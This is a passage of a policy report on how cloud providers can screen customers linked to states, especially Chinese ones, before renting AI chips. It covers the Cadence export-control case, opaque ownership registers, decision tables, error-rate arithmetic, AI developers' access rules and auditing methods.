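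The most serious allegation is that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset, as US intelligence agencies reportedly believe. Beijing calls the allegation baseless, and Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her over it. The allegation can't be checked in a company register, because an intelligence service that works through an executive needs no shares, loan or directorship. A cloud provider has no means of finding such a link and should leave that to governments.

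### Cadence and the street that did not exist

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes tools for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, so the state link is beyond doubt. NUDT also awarded the largest contract in WireScreen's records.

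The US Bureau of Industry and Security put China's National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List in February 2015. Cadence's Shanghai subsidiary kept selling to "Central South CAD Center", a customer since 2002 and an alias for the university. Between September 2015 and September 2020, the subsidiary sold or lent the center hardware, software and chip designs worth $45.3 million in 56 transactions, according to the bureau's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025).

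On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed employees that sales to the university would need licences. Employees in China wrote in a sales presentation that BIS had "embargoed" four supercomputer centers, including the university. Some of them then hid the real recipient from the company's compliance officers or failed to disclose it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025), which draws on the Justice Department's papers. In May 2015 one employee told colleagues by email to be careful about the name they used for the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive".

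Cadence employees almost certainly knew of the customer's link to the university. They installed hardware on its campus in Changsha, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals, according to prosecutors quoted in RCR Wireless' *Cadence hit with $140.6 million in fines for tech export violations*. The customer database listed the address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the campus.

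| Check on "Central South CAD Center" | When it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Ask the sales staff and engineers who the customer was | From the day of the listing in February 2015 |
| Look up the address on a map | At any time |
| Compare the address with those on the Entity List | June 2019, when BIS added other numbers on Deya Road |
| Screen the name against the Entity List | June 2022, when BIS added it as an alias |

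The last check would have come 21 months after Cadence stopped the sales in September 2020. The company's American lawyers found the link that month, after tightening their checks in response to a change in section 744.21, the rule on military end users.

Cadence then agreed to move the center's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with the center and supplied processors for the university's supercomputers. Cadence transferred software and designs to Phytium before putting the company on hold on 31 March 2021, about a week before BIS listed it. When a customer whose account has just closed proposes a successor, the provider should first check the successor's staff and address against the old customer's file.

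Cadence admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) and accepted a criminal fine of $72.5 million (80 percent of the legal maximum), forfeiture of the $45.3 million, and three years' probation. BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $95 million. The two agencies credited some payments against each other, so the net total was a little over $140 million, about three times the value of the exports. Cadence must also complete two internal audits of its export compliance, according to Crowell's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement*.

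A provider that only rented computing power to the same university would usually have needed no licence. But the same methods of concealment would work equally well for a cloud account, and the same failure could occur inside the provider, with the staff who check customers not knowing a name that the staff who deal with the customer know. Sales staff had little reason to volunteer that information when the center was a "key account". A provider can ask its account managers and engineers to sign a statement each year saying who actually uses their largest accounts.

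Another of the charges is directly relevant to cloud accounts. After BIS listed Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC and Mikron, Cadence closed their accounts, but gaps in its systems let all three keep downloading software. They could not use most of it because Cadence did not send them licence keys. A provider that drops a customer should cancel every log-in, access key and reseller account, then check a few days later that none still works.

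### Closed registers and offshore owners

Most of these checks depend on records that foreigners can read, and such records have become harder to get in China. Reuters reported in 2023 that Wind, a leading Chinese data company, had stopped giving some foreign clients details such as companies' shareholding structures, and other Chinese services also cut back access from abroad. Hiring an investigator there is also risky. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks, and detained its five Chinese staff.

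A provider can still ask a customer for an extract from the official register showing the customer's 18-character code, and have a lawyer in China confirm it. It can also save a dated copy of each tender notice or register entry it finds, because the page may be gone by the time an official asks for it. Neither step restores the provider's ability to search for the customer's links without the customer knowing.

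Offshore holding companies can legally hide their owners. The Cayman Islands do not open their registers of shareholders to the public, so ownership usually can't be traced past a Cayman company unless it is listed on a stock exchange or another country requires it to disclose its owners. Apex was easy to trace because its Singapore records named both its immediate and its ultimate holding company.

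In many Chinese internet groups, foreign investors hold shares in a Cayman company that has contractual rights to the profits of a Chinese business whose shares belong to other people. Alibaba Group Holding has such rights. A verifier who traces only shareholdings will find no connection between the two companies, so the annual report, which describes the contracts, is a better source.

Singapore keeps a register of the people who control its companies, but only public agencies can see their names. Since June 2025, its public company profiles have had to show whether a director or shareholder is a nominee, though not for whom. If a profile shows a nominee, a provider can ask for the nominee agreement. A profile that shows none proves little, because an owner who uses a nominee to hide has a reason not to declare it.

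### Honest companies that look the same

A young AI company in Singapore may have a Cayman parent because its investors asked for one, a hired local director because the law requires a resident on the board, and its company secretary's office as its address because its six employees work from home. It may borrow against its chips because nobody will lend to it otherwise. If its founders moved from Shenzhen, reporters may accuse it of "Singapore-washing", in which Chinese firms settle in Singapore to reduce their exposure to tension with Washington. Some firms do this to evade controls, and others to win foreign customers who distrust a Chinese address.

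A sign is more useful when it is much more common among fronts than among honest companies. Suppose that 1,000 new companies apply to a provider and 20 of them are fronts. If 90 percent of the fronts and 60 percent of the honest companies share an address with their company secretary, this sign flags 18 fronts and 588 honest companies, so only 3 percent of the flagged companies are fronts. Now suppose that half of the fronts, but only 2 percent of the honest companies, have pledged their equipment to an undisclosed backer headquartered in China. This sign flags 10 fronts and about 20 honest companies, so about a third of the flagged companies are fronts.

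The percentages are invented, but the ordering is probably right. A provider with limited staff should spend its time on financing, large unexplained payments and mismatches between the people on the register and those who run the company, and treat age and address as background. The honest firms can usually clear themselves quickly by showing a loan agreement, a list of investors and a staff list that matches the log-ins. A front could forge all three, but it would have to keep the forgeries consistent with its bank's and lender's records and its employees' accounts.

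### How often ownership data is wrong

Studies have measured errors in the sources that ownership databases rely on. In 2012 the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman published *Global Shell Games*, a test of firms that set up companies for clients. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a confidential company. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens checked identity better than those in rich countries such as the United States, so the firm that set up an offshore company may have properly identified its owner, but a verifier may still be unable to look the owner up.

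Since 2022, Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to register their owners. In 2023, researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick found that the owner's identity was still missing or hidden from the public for 71 percent of the properties these companies held. Many of the gaps were legal, for example because a trust held the property, so the figure reflects the register's limits more than false reporting.

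Neither percentage is an error rate for the commercial services that sell ownership data. These services copy official registers and add news, court records and their own research, so they fill some of the registers' gaps but not all. They also introduce errors when they match records by name alone. Users can also misread a correct record, as the Pentagon did when it mistook WuXi's share of a fund for the fund's share of WuXi.

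A provider can test how often its ownership-lookup service misses an owner of 25 percent or more by looking up, say, 100 customers whose share registers and shareholders' agreements it already holds. If the service misses such an owner for 10 of them, the true rate for customers like these is probably between 5 and 18 percent. The rate for fronts will be higher, because customers who hand over their documents mostly have nothing to hide. The provider can get some idea of how much higher by adding a few known fronts, such as Skycom or Central South CAD Center, and searching only the data that was available before they were exposed.

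## Deciding whether and how to serve a state-linked customer

After completing its checks, a provider can serve the customer on ordinary terms, serve it under conditions, apply for a licence, report it to a government or refuse it. The provider may do more than one of these, since a licence usually comes with conditions and a provider that refuses a customer may also report it.

### Five possible outcomes

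A provider that serves a customer on ordinary terms still needs a dated note of why it approved the customer, because the customer may ask for ten times as many chips a year later.

Conditions on the service limit the damage if a customer's answers turn out to be false. Common conditions include a cap on the number of chips, a list of named users, a ban on resale, a duty to announce new owners and a right to suspend the account. The US government's conditions for licensing chips to China, published in the Federal Register, are a strict example. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list the remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A cloud provider can ask a reseller for the same list.

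Getting a licence takes more work. Under the remote access rule, the company shipping the chips applies, or the operator does if it already has them. The applicant needs the customer's help to describe who owns the customer and what it will use the chips for. The operator should not give the customer access to the chips until BIS has decided.

An American provider that blocks a sanctioned party's property or rejects its payment must report this to OFAC within ten business days. Outside such cases, cloud providers have no binding duty to share what they know about customers with the government, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. A provider can still report a suspect customer to BIS voluntarily. It should do so before it closes the account, because closure warns the customer. Investigators sometimes ask banks to keep an account open for the same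 reason. The provider cannot delay closure, however, if the customer is a blocked party or a military-intelligence user.

A provider may refuse a customer because the law requires it or because the customer's evidence doesn't satisfy the provider. If it refuses an honest customer for lack of evidence, it should say which answer was missing so that the customer can supply it, but it should not tell a suspected front how it detected it.

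### A decision table

The table assumes H100 chips in a data center outside the United States with no other Chinese customers on the site. An order of 758 H100s passes the remote access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP.

| Customer and declared use | Up to 64 chips | 65 to 757 chips | 758 chips or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, no US arms embargo on its country | Serve | Conditions: named users | Conditions; ask why it needs so many |
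| Defence or intelligence body, no embargo | Conditions | Conditions; senior approval | Conditions; senior approval; written limits on use |
| State-owned enterprise, no embargo, for its own trade | Serve | Conditions: named users | Conditions; ask which other state bodies will share the chips |
| Sovereign fund or company it backs, no embargo, training models | Serve | Conditions; see the shareholders' agreement | Conditions; licence if a Chinese partner takes part or gets the model |
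| Private firm with military ties, no embargo | Conditions | Conditions; see the defence contracts | Conditions; senior approval |
| Any customer with its ultimate parent in China, civilian use | Conditions | Conditions; add to the site's total | Licence |
| The same, military or intelligence use | Refuse; consider a report | Refuse; consider a report | Refuse; report |
| Party that OFAC has blocked | Refuse; report to OFAC | Refuse; report to OFAC | Refuse; report to OFAC |
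| Owner or real user unknown | Ordinary processors only, until it answers | Refuse | Refuse |

Several cells are stricter than the law. For example, a provider may often lawfully rent a few chips to a Chinese arms maker, but the table lists such orders as refusals at any size because even one server can be useful for military work. Small orders for civilian work pass easily because a few dozen chips give a state nothing it could not get elsewhere.

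The rows for China do not fit every embargoed country, because American sanctions on Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Russia are much stricter.

The remote access rule does not cover chips in Virginia, so the provider has no licence to apply for and must decide alone whether to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese customer. The same conditions make sense in this case, along with a voluntary letter to BIS. Such requests may be uncommon, because Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries, where Washington finds it harder to collect intelligence on them.

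The provider should reassess a customer's place in the table when an order crosses into the next column, when the customer's ownership changes, or when its actual use no longer matches the declared use.

### Four invented customers

Suppose a transport ministry in South America asks for 32 H100s to plan bus routes. The provider finds the ministry in the official gazette, calls a number from the government directory, confirms that the treasury will pay, and accepts the order. If the ministry later asks for 300 more chips to analyse street camera footage, the order moves one column to the right, and the provider asks whether the police will have accounts.

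A state-owned Chinese shipping line wants 400 H100s in a Spanish data center to schedule containers. The line has no known military contracts, and the order looks modest for a site with 5,000 H100s. But the operator already rents 400 to a games studio in Shenzhen, so the two customers would together have 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence. Rather than apply for one, most operators would probably offer the line 357 chips, which would keep the site just below the licensing threshold.

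The third customer is an AI developer in a country under no embargo. The country's sovereign wealth fund owns 60 percent of the developer. The developer asks for 4,000 H100s for six months, about 17.5 million chip-hours, to train a language model. That is more than six times what DeepSeek reported for the main training run of its V3 model. The shareholders' agreement is reassuring, because it gives the fund two board seats but no right to the model. However, a separate contract, which the provider sees only because it asks about partners, promises the finished model to a company in Hangzhou. Under BIS's reading of the rule, the developer is renting "for" a Chinese company, so the provider needs a licence. If the developer drops the partner, the provider can serve the developer under conditions.

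The last customer is a four-month-old translation company in Singapore that wants 16 H100s. The provider searches Chinese award notices and finds that a defence university recently ordered two rented servers with eight H100s each. A Shenzhen trading firm won the contract, and its only director also signs for the translation company. Sixteen chips come to 2 percent of the threshold, so the rental might well be lawful. One person can direct several companies, so the provider asks for an explanation. When the customer can't name any translation clients, the provider refuses the order and sends the award notice and the company register extracts to BIS.

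### Four designs and who supports them

The available rules differ mainly in what prompts a provider to look closely at a customer, and none would have stopped the translation company.

| Design | Who supports it | Which of the four customers it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by list | Egan and Heim, for large orders; Tan, as a first step | None, unless BIS has listed the shipping line |
| Refusal or licence by headquarters | BIS; the House Select Committee on China; Anthropic for its own models | The shipping line |
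| Checks triggered by the amount of computing power | Egan and Heim; Microsoft; Tan in part | The fund-backed developer |
| Tiers of risk | The Biden administration in January 2025 | The shipping line; perhaps the developer, depending on its country |

**Lists** are easy to apply and predictable. A company can find out whether it is listed and ask for removal, and two providers that screen the same name should reach the same answer. Their weakness is delay, as when BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had blocked it. In 2023, researchers from CSET and the Center for a New American Security considered a broader control that would stop American providers from giving any cloud service to China's military, security or intelligence bodies, whichever chips were involved. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan urged BIS in a similar direction in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a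 Service* (2023). They wrote that cloud access allows more precise control than chip exports, and they wanted the government to use this precision against military modernisation, domestic surveillance and intelligence work.

Such a control requires someone to distinguish military users from commercial ones. CSET conceded that one can almost never be confident that a Chinese entity is purely commercial. It also expected some foreign providers to take Americans off their sales teams so that American law would no longer apply to the sale.

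**Headquarters rules** avoid that problem because they don't depend on a customer's military ties. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued for them in June 2026, when BIS confirmed that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences for chips. He said that Chinese security law binds a company wherever it operates, so a subsidiary should never get chips that its parent could not buy (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, however, recommended against restricting cloud access for all entities in China because this looked infeasible and could do harm.

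Moolenaar's argument is strong for a company that trains large models, since the Chinese state could obtain the models. It is much weaker for the shipping line, whose business is moving containers. BIS's remote access rule partly reflects this difference, because the headquarters test matters only above a certain amount of computing power.

**Size triggers** determine which customers a provider checks, not which it refuses. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that customers of any nationality whose computing use approached the scale of training GPT-4, then among the most powerful models, should have to prove their identity, beneficial owners and purpose. Training at that scale cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would have applied to a handful of customers. Providers would tell the government about those that matched a "high-risk" profile. The suggested warning signs included presence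 on a US list, directors with close ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country and funding from an unclear source.

Their threshold measures total operations, while BIS's measures peak speed, regardless of how long the rental lasts. Total operations are the better measure for detecting a state that is secretly training a powerful model. Peak speed suits an exporter, which knows how many chips it ships but not how long they will run.

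A customer can get under either threshold by splitting its order. Bank customers did this after American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress later made the practice a crime. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information to spot customers who place small orders with several of them, but American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other.

**Tiers** sort customers into levels with different terms. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, now rescinded, was the most ambitious attempt. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could earn a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere. Companies from other countries under no arms embargo could earn approval for named places. Small amounts of computing power could go to most of the world without approval. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export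 Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the scheme. Public tiers offend the countries in the lower ones, and some of those countries were American allies. A provider can avoid giving this offense by using tiers privately, as in the decision table.

Providers should refuse customers on the sanctions list outright, use the location of a customer's headquarters to decide whether a licence is needed, and use the size of the order to decide how many staff hours to spend on checks. Tan proposes a similar approach for the government, with strict checks on listed companies and their affiliates and an audit of any renter that passes a set amount of computing power. But front companies appear on no list and can keep their orders small, so providers should also check some small customers against tenders and loan records, especially new companies that ask for AI chips.

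BIS could not apply any of these designs fully to chips in the United States unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. The bill may also need changes. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

### AI developers' own ownership rules

Many customers rent a finished model instead of chips, and the model's developer can set its own rules for them. Anthropic went furthest in September 2025, when it barred companies whose owners put them under the control of a country where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in those countries. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025),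 such companies may have to share data or help intelligence services, and might use Anthropic's models to improve their own.

Anthropic's updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, it covers Claude models on Anthropic's own services, on outside cloud platforms and through resellers, and it applies to companies in which people from an unsupported country hold majority control. Anthropic calls the update a clarification of the 2025 rule. Nationality alone is not a reason for refusal, so a Russian who works for an independent company in a supported country may use Claude (The Geek, *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, 2026).

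Anthropic's test differs from the government's. If a Hangzhou group owns all of a Singapore company, a cloud provider can rent 100 H100s to that company without a licence but may not give it access to Claude through the same account. If a group on the Entity List owns exactly 50 percent of the company, the Affiliates Rule would restrict the company once the suspension ends. Anthropic's threshold of more than 50 percent would not cover it, though the broader wording on control might. Anthropic's test also does not exclude companies for state ownership as such, so a state-owned company from a supported country passes however closely its government directs the business.

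Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies has been hard to enforce. The Financial Times found that Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had given staff Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises the findings and notes that this reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. Anthropic responded by checking signs such as the time zone of a user's computer and closing services that relay requests through accounts abroad. At the time, it described itself as the only leading AI developer that refuses Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries outside China.

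Since 20 November, OpenAI has instead screened outside services that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Screening a few resellers is less work than tracing the owners of every customer, but a reseller that passes can still have a front company among its clients.

Identity checks also produce uneven results. Some Claude users said they lost their accounts after passing a check with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs after similar checks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had published no total of checks or closures, so outsiders cannot tell how often it makes mistakes.

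### What error rates do to a decision

When few customers hide a link to a state, even a good check mostly flags customers that have no such link. For example, if a provider has 10,000 company customers and 50 of them hide a link, a check that catches 80 percent of the 50 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will flag 40 customers with a hidden link and 199 without one.

| | Hide a state link | Do not | Total |
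|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only one in six flagged customers is a front. A provider that refused every flagged customer would mostly turn away honest companies, many of them probably young firms with foreign investors. A flag therefore justifies asking a customer questions but is a poor reason to refuse service.

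Suppose the provider then spends four hours on each of the 239 customers, reviewing loan records, log-ins and large payments, and that this second check confirms 90 percent of the fronts and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the honest customers. That leaves 36 fronts and about 10 honest customers, so nearly four in five of the remaining customers hide a link. The reviews take about 950 hours, roughly half a year for one person, and the provider now misses 14 fronts instead of 10.

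The provider could instead give the second check to all 10,000 customers and treat a flag from either check as an alarm. It would then catch 49 of the 50 but wrongly flag about 690 honest companies, and the reviews would occupy more than twenty people for a year. That might be worth it for a provider with 200 customers who each rent thousands of chips, but it makes no sense for one with 10,000 small accounts.

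These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same company register, a front company that fools one will usually fool the other, and both will flag an honest company whose entry is wrong. The second check should therefore use records compiled by someone else, such as a lender.

Starting with a riskier group also makes a larger share of the flags correct. Suppose that 500 of the customers want large numbers of chips, and 25 of those hide a state link. The original check alone flags 20 of the 25 and about 10 of the other 475, so about two in three flagged customers do hide a link. This is the best practical argument for Egan and Heim's size trigger, but it holds only if fronts tend to place large orders, and Chinese procurement records suggest that many would not.

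### Will customers move to Chinese clouds?

Critics of strict controls expect refused customers to turn to Chinese providers. CSET made this point to BIS in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, adding that controls would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and leave Americans knowing less about Chinese AI. It concluded that these drawbacks outweighed the benefits, but said the benefits were small only as long as China's chips were not far behind everyone else's.

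That condition no longer seems to hold. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of American output. Measured by TPP, the 15,000 B200s in Osaka, most of which Tencent was renting, equal 10,000 B300s. Replacing that site's chips would take 6 to 16 percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 production. Large customers therefore can't move to Chinese chips in large numbers soon.

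A small customer, such as a ministry that needs 32 chips to plan bus routes, will find them elsewhere if refused, and may then stay with a Chinese provider for years. Tan also warns that the cost of checking users could push data centers in South-East Asia towards Chinese suppliers, once those suppliers have chips to export, and that much of the region's planned capacity is already promised to Chinese customers for five to seven years. The displacement objection is a good reason for a provider to serve small civilian customers readily and answer them quickly, but a poor reason to rent thousands of chips to a company that will not name its users.

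Tan also argues for keeping Chinese customers on the grounds that American intelligence agencies can watch them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Nobody outside the government can judge how much it learns this way. The argument applies to providers that American law can reach, so it is weak for a site in Malaysia that a Singapore company runs.

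### Will other states retaliate?

China imposed rare earth controls in October 2025, partly in response to the Affiliates Rule and partly in response to American tariffs. In the truce that suspended both the controls and the rule, China also agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet production at 93 percent and notes that American arms makers depend on those magnets.

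Beijing was responding to a government rule that reached thousands of companies. It is unlikely to cut off magnets over one cloud company's refusal to serve a translation firm with 16 chips. The risk of retaliation is therefore mostly for officials to weigh when they write rules. A provider with offices or customers in China faces a narrower risk, because Chinese law lets local companies sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them. The provider can reduce that risk by basing each refusal on missing evidence about the customer rather than on nationality.

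Other governments may object too. American rules restrict whom data centers in other countries may serve, and Tan expects friction with the South-East Asian states that host them. Heim and colleagues also warned that American providers might lose foreign public-sector customers because of oversight, and that AI work could move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopted similar oversight. So far, the United States has acted mostly alone.

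### The chips that Washington licensed

The most awkward objection concerns the American government's own conduct. On 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released the remote access rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the export licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips. According to the records, the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of these chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, on 21 applications. Suppliers had asked for 3.4 million. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact count, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports the same total in round figures.

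| Company | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other Chinese companies | 607,868 |

The four named companies are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and they received 31 percent of the approvals. Even if every chip were the weaker H200, the total would be 13.9 billion TPP, about 1,160 times the threshold at which a rental now needs a licence. Tencent alone got approval to own at least four times the computing power of the Osaka site.

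In May, Reuters reported that no H200s had arrived in China despite approval. In July, a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, and the public records do not show how many arrived.

A cloud provider could reasonably ask why it should spend weeks checking a Chinese customer that Washington was ready to supply directly. One answer is that BIS reviewed the applications for direct supply case by case and attached conditions, and the remote access rule requires the same procedure when the chips are in Spain. The H200 is also weaker than the B200 and B300, which a Chinese company may be able to use only by renting. These points show that the two policies are formally consistent, but they don't explain why the government approved so many chips for companies that its own defence department calls military. Chris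 McGuire, the former official, called those companies' share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review.

Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, says are fronts for smuggling. Reporters for The New York Times found empty offices at both companies' addresses, and ownership ties to companies under US sanctions. If Mast is right, visiting the addresses, one of the cheapest checks available, would have raised questions about both companies.

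The US licences weaken the case for refusing customers simply because they are Chinese, since the government itself has not done so. Providers should still refuse customers that lie about who will use the chips, even if the government grants more licences.

### How an auditor can test a programme

The number of alarms is a poor measure of whether a programme works. In the invented example, the provider would get 239 alarms if it had 50 hidden customers and 200 if it had none. A small change in the false-alarm rate would hide that difference. The number of reports to the government is no better a measure. American banks filed few of the reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise. Egan and Heim cite the case as evidence that companies comply once they face real penalties. But the extra reports did not show that banks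 had become better at finding criminals, and customers also became more evasive.

Reviewing a random sample of cleared customers would rarely find a front company. With 10 fronts among 9,761 cleared companies, an auditor who recognizes every front would still have only about a one in four chance of finding any in a sample of 300. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to review roughly 2,500 files.

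An auditor can test a provider's screening with planted customers, because the auditor knows in advance which ones have state links. Findley, Nielson and Sharman used much the same method for *Global Shell Games*. The auditor could prepare 30 applicants with a hidden state link, six for each of the usual ways of hiding one, namely new shell companies, aliases, intermediary buyers, nominee owners and backers who lend instead of buying shares. It should add 30 honest applicants with the same outward features, such as a Cayman parent or a hired director, so that a provider can't score perfectly by refusing everybody.

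The auditor must not put false entries in a public register, so it is easier to run the tests with real companies whose owners agree to take part. One senior manager should hold a sealed list of the tests, the sales staff should not know about them, and each test should stop before any chips are switched on.

If the provider catches 24 of the 30, its true detection rate is probably between 61 and 92 percent. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. Results for a single method are much less certain, since catching four of six is consistent with a rate anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. A regulator could pool test results from many providers to learn which methods get through most often, which no single provider can do.

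An auditor can run some tests without inventing a company. It can order 800 H100s through four existing Chinese customers that have agreed to help, 200 for each, and see whether the operator notices that the combined total exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. It can give the same 40 files to two teams of reviewers and count how often they disagree, which would have been useful for the Claude accounts that passed one check and failed the next. It can also ask the operator to cut off a customer and then try all of that customer's old log-ins and access keys, which would have exposed the gaps at Cadence.

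Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that American and European AI rules lacked practical means of random inspection. Under BIS's remote access rule, officials can now read a file of customer checks, but the file shows only that someone asked the questions. To verify the answers, an official would have to pick customers at random and compare their declared owners and users with payment records and log-ins.
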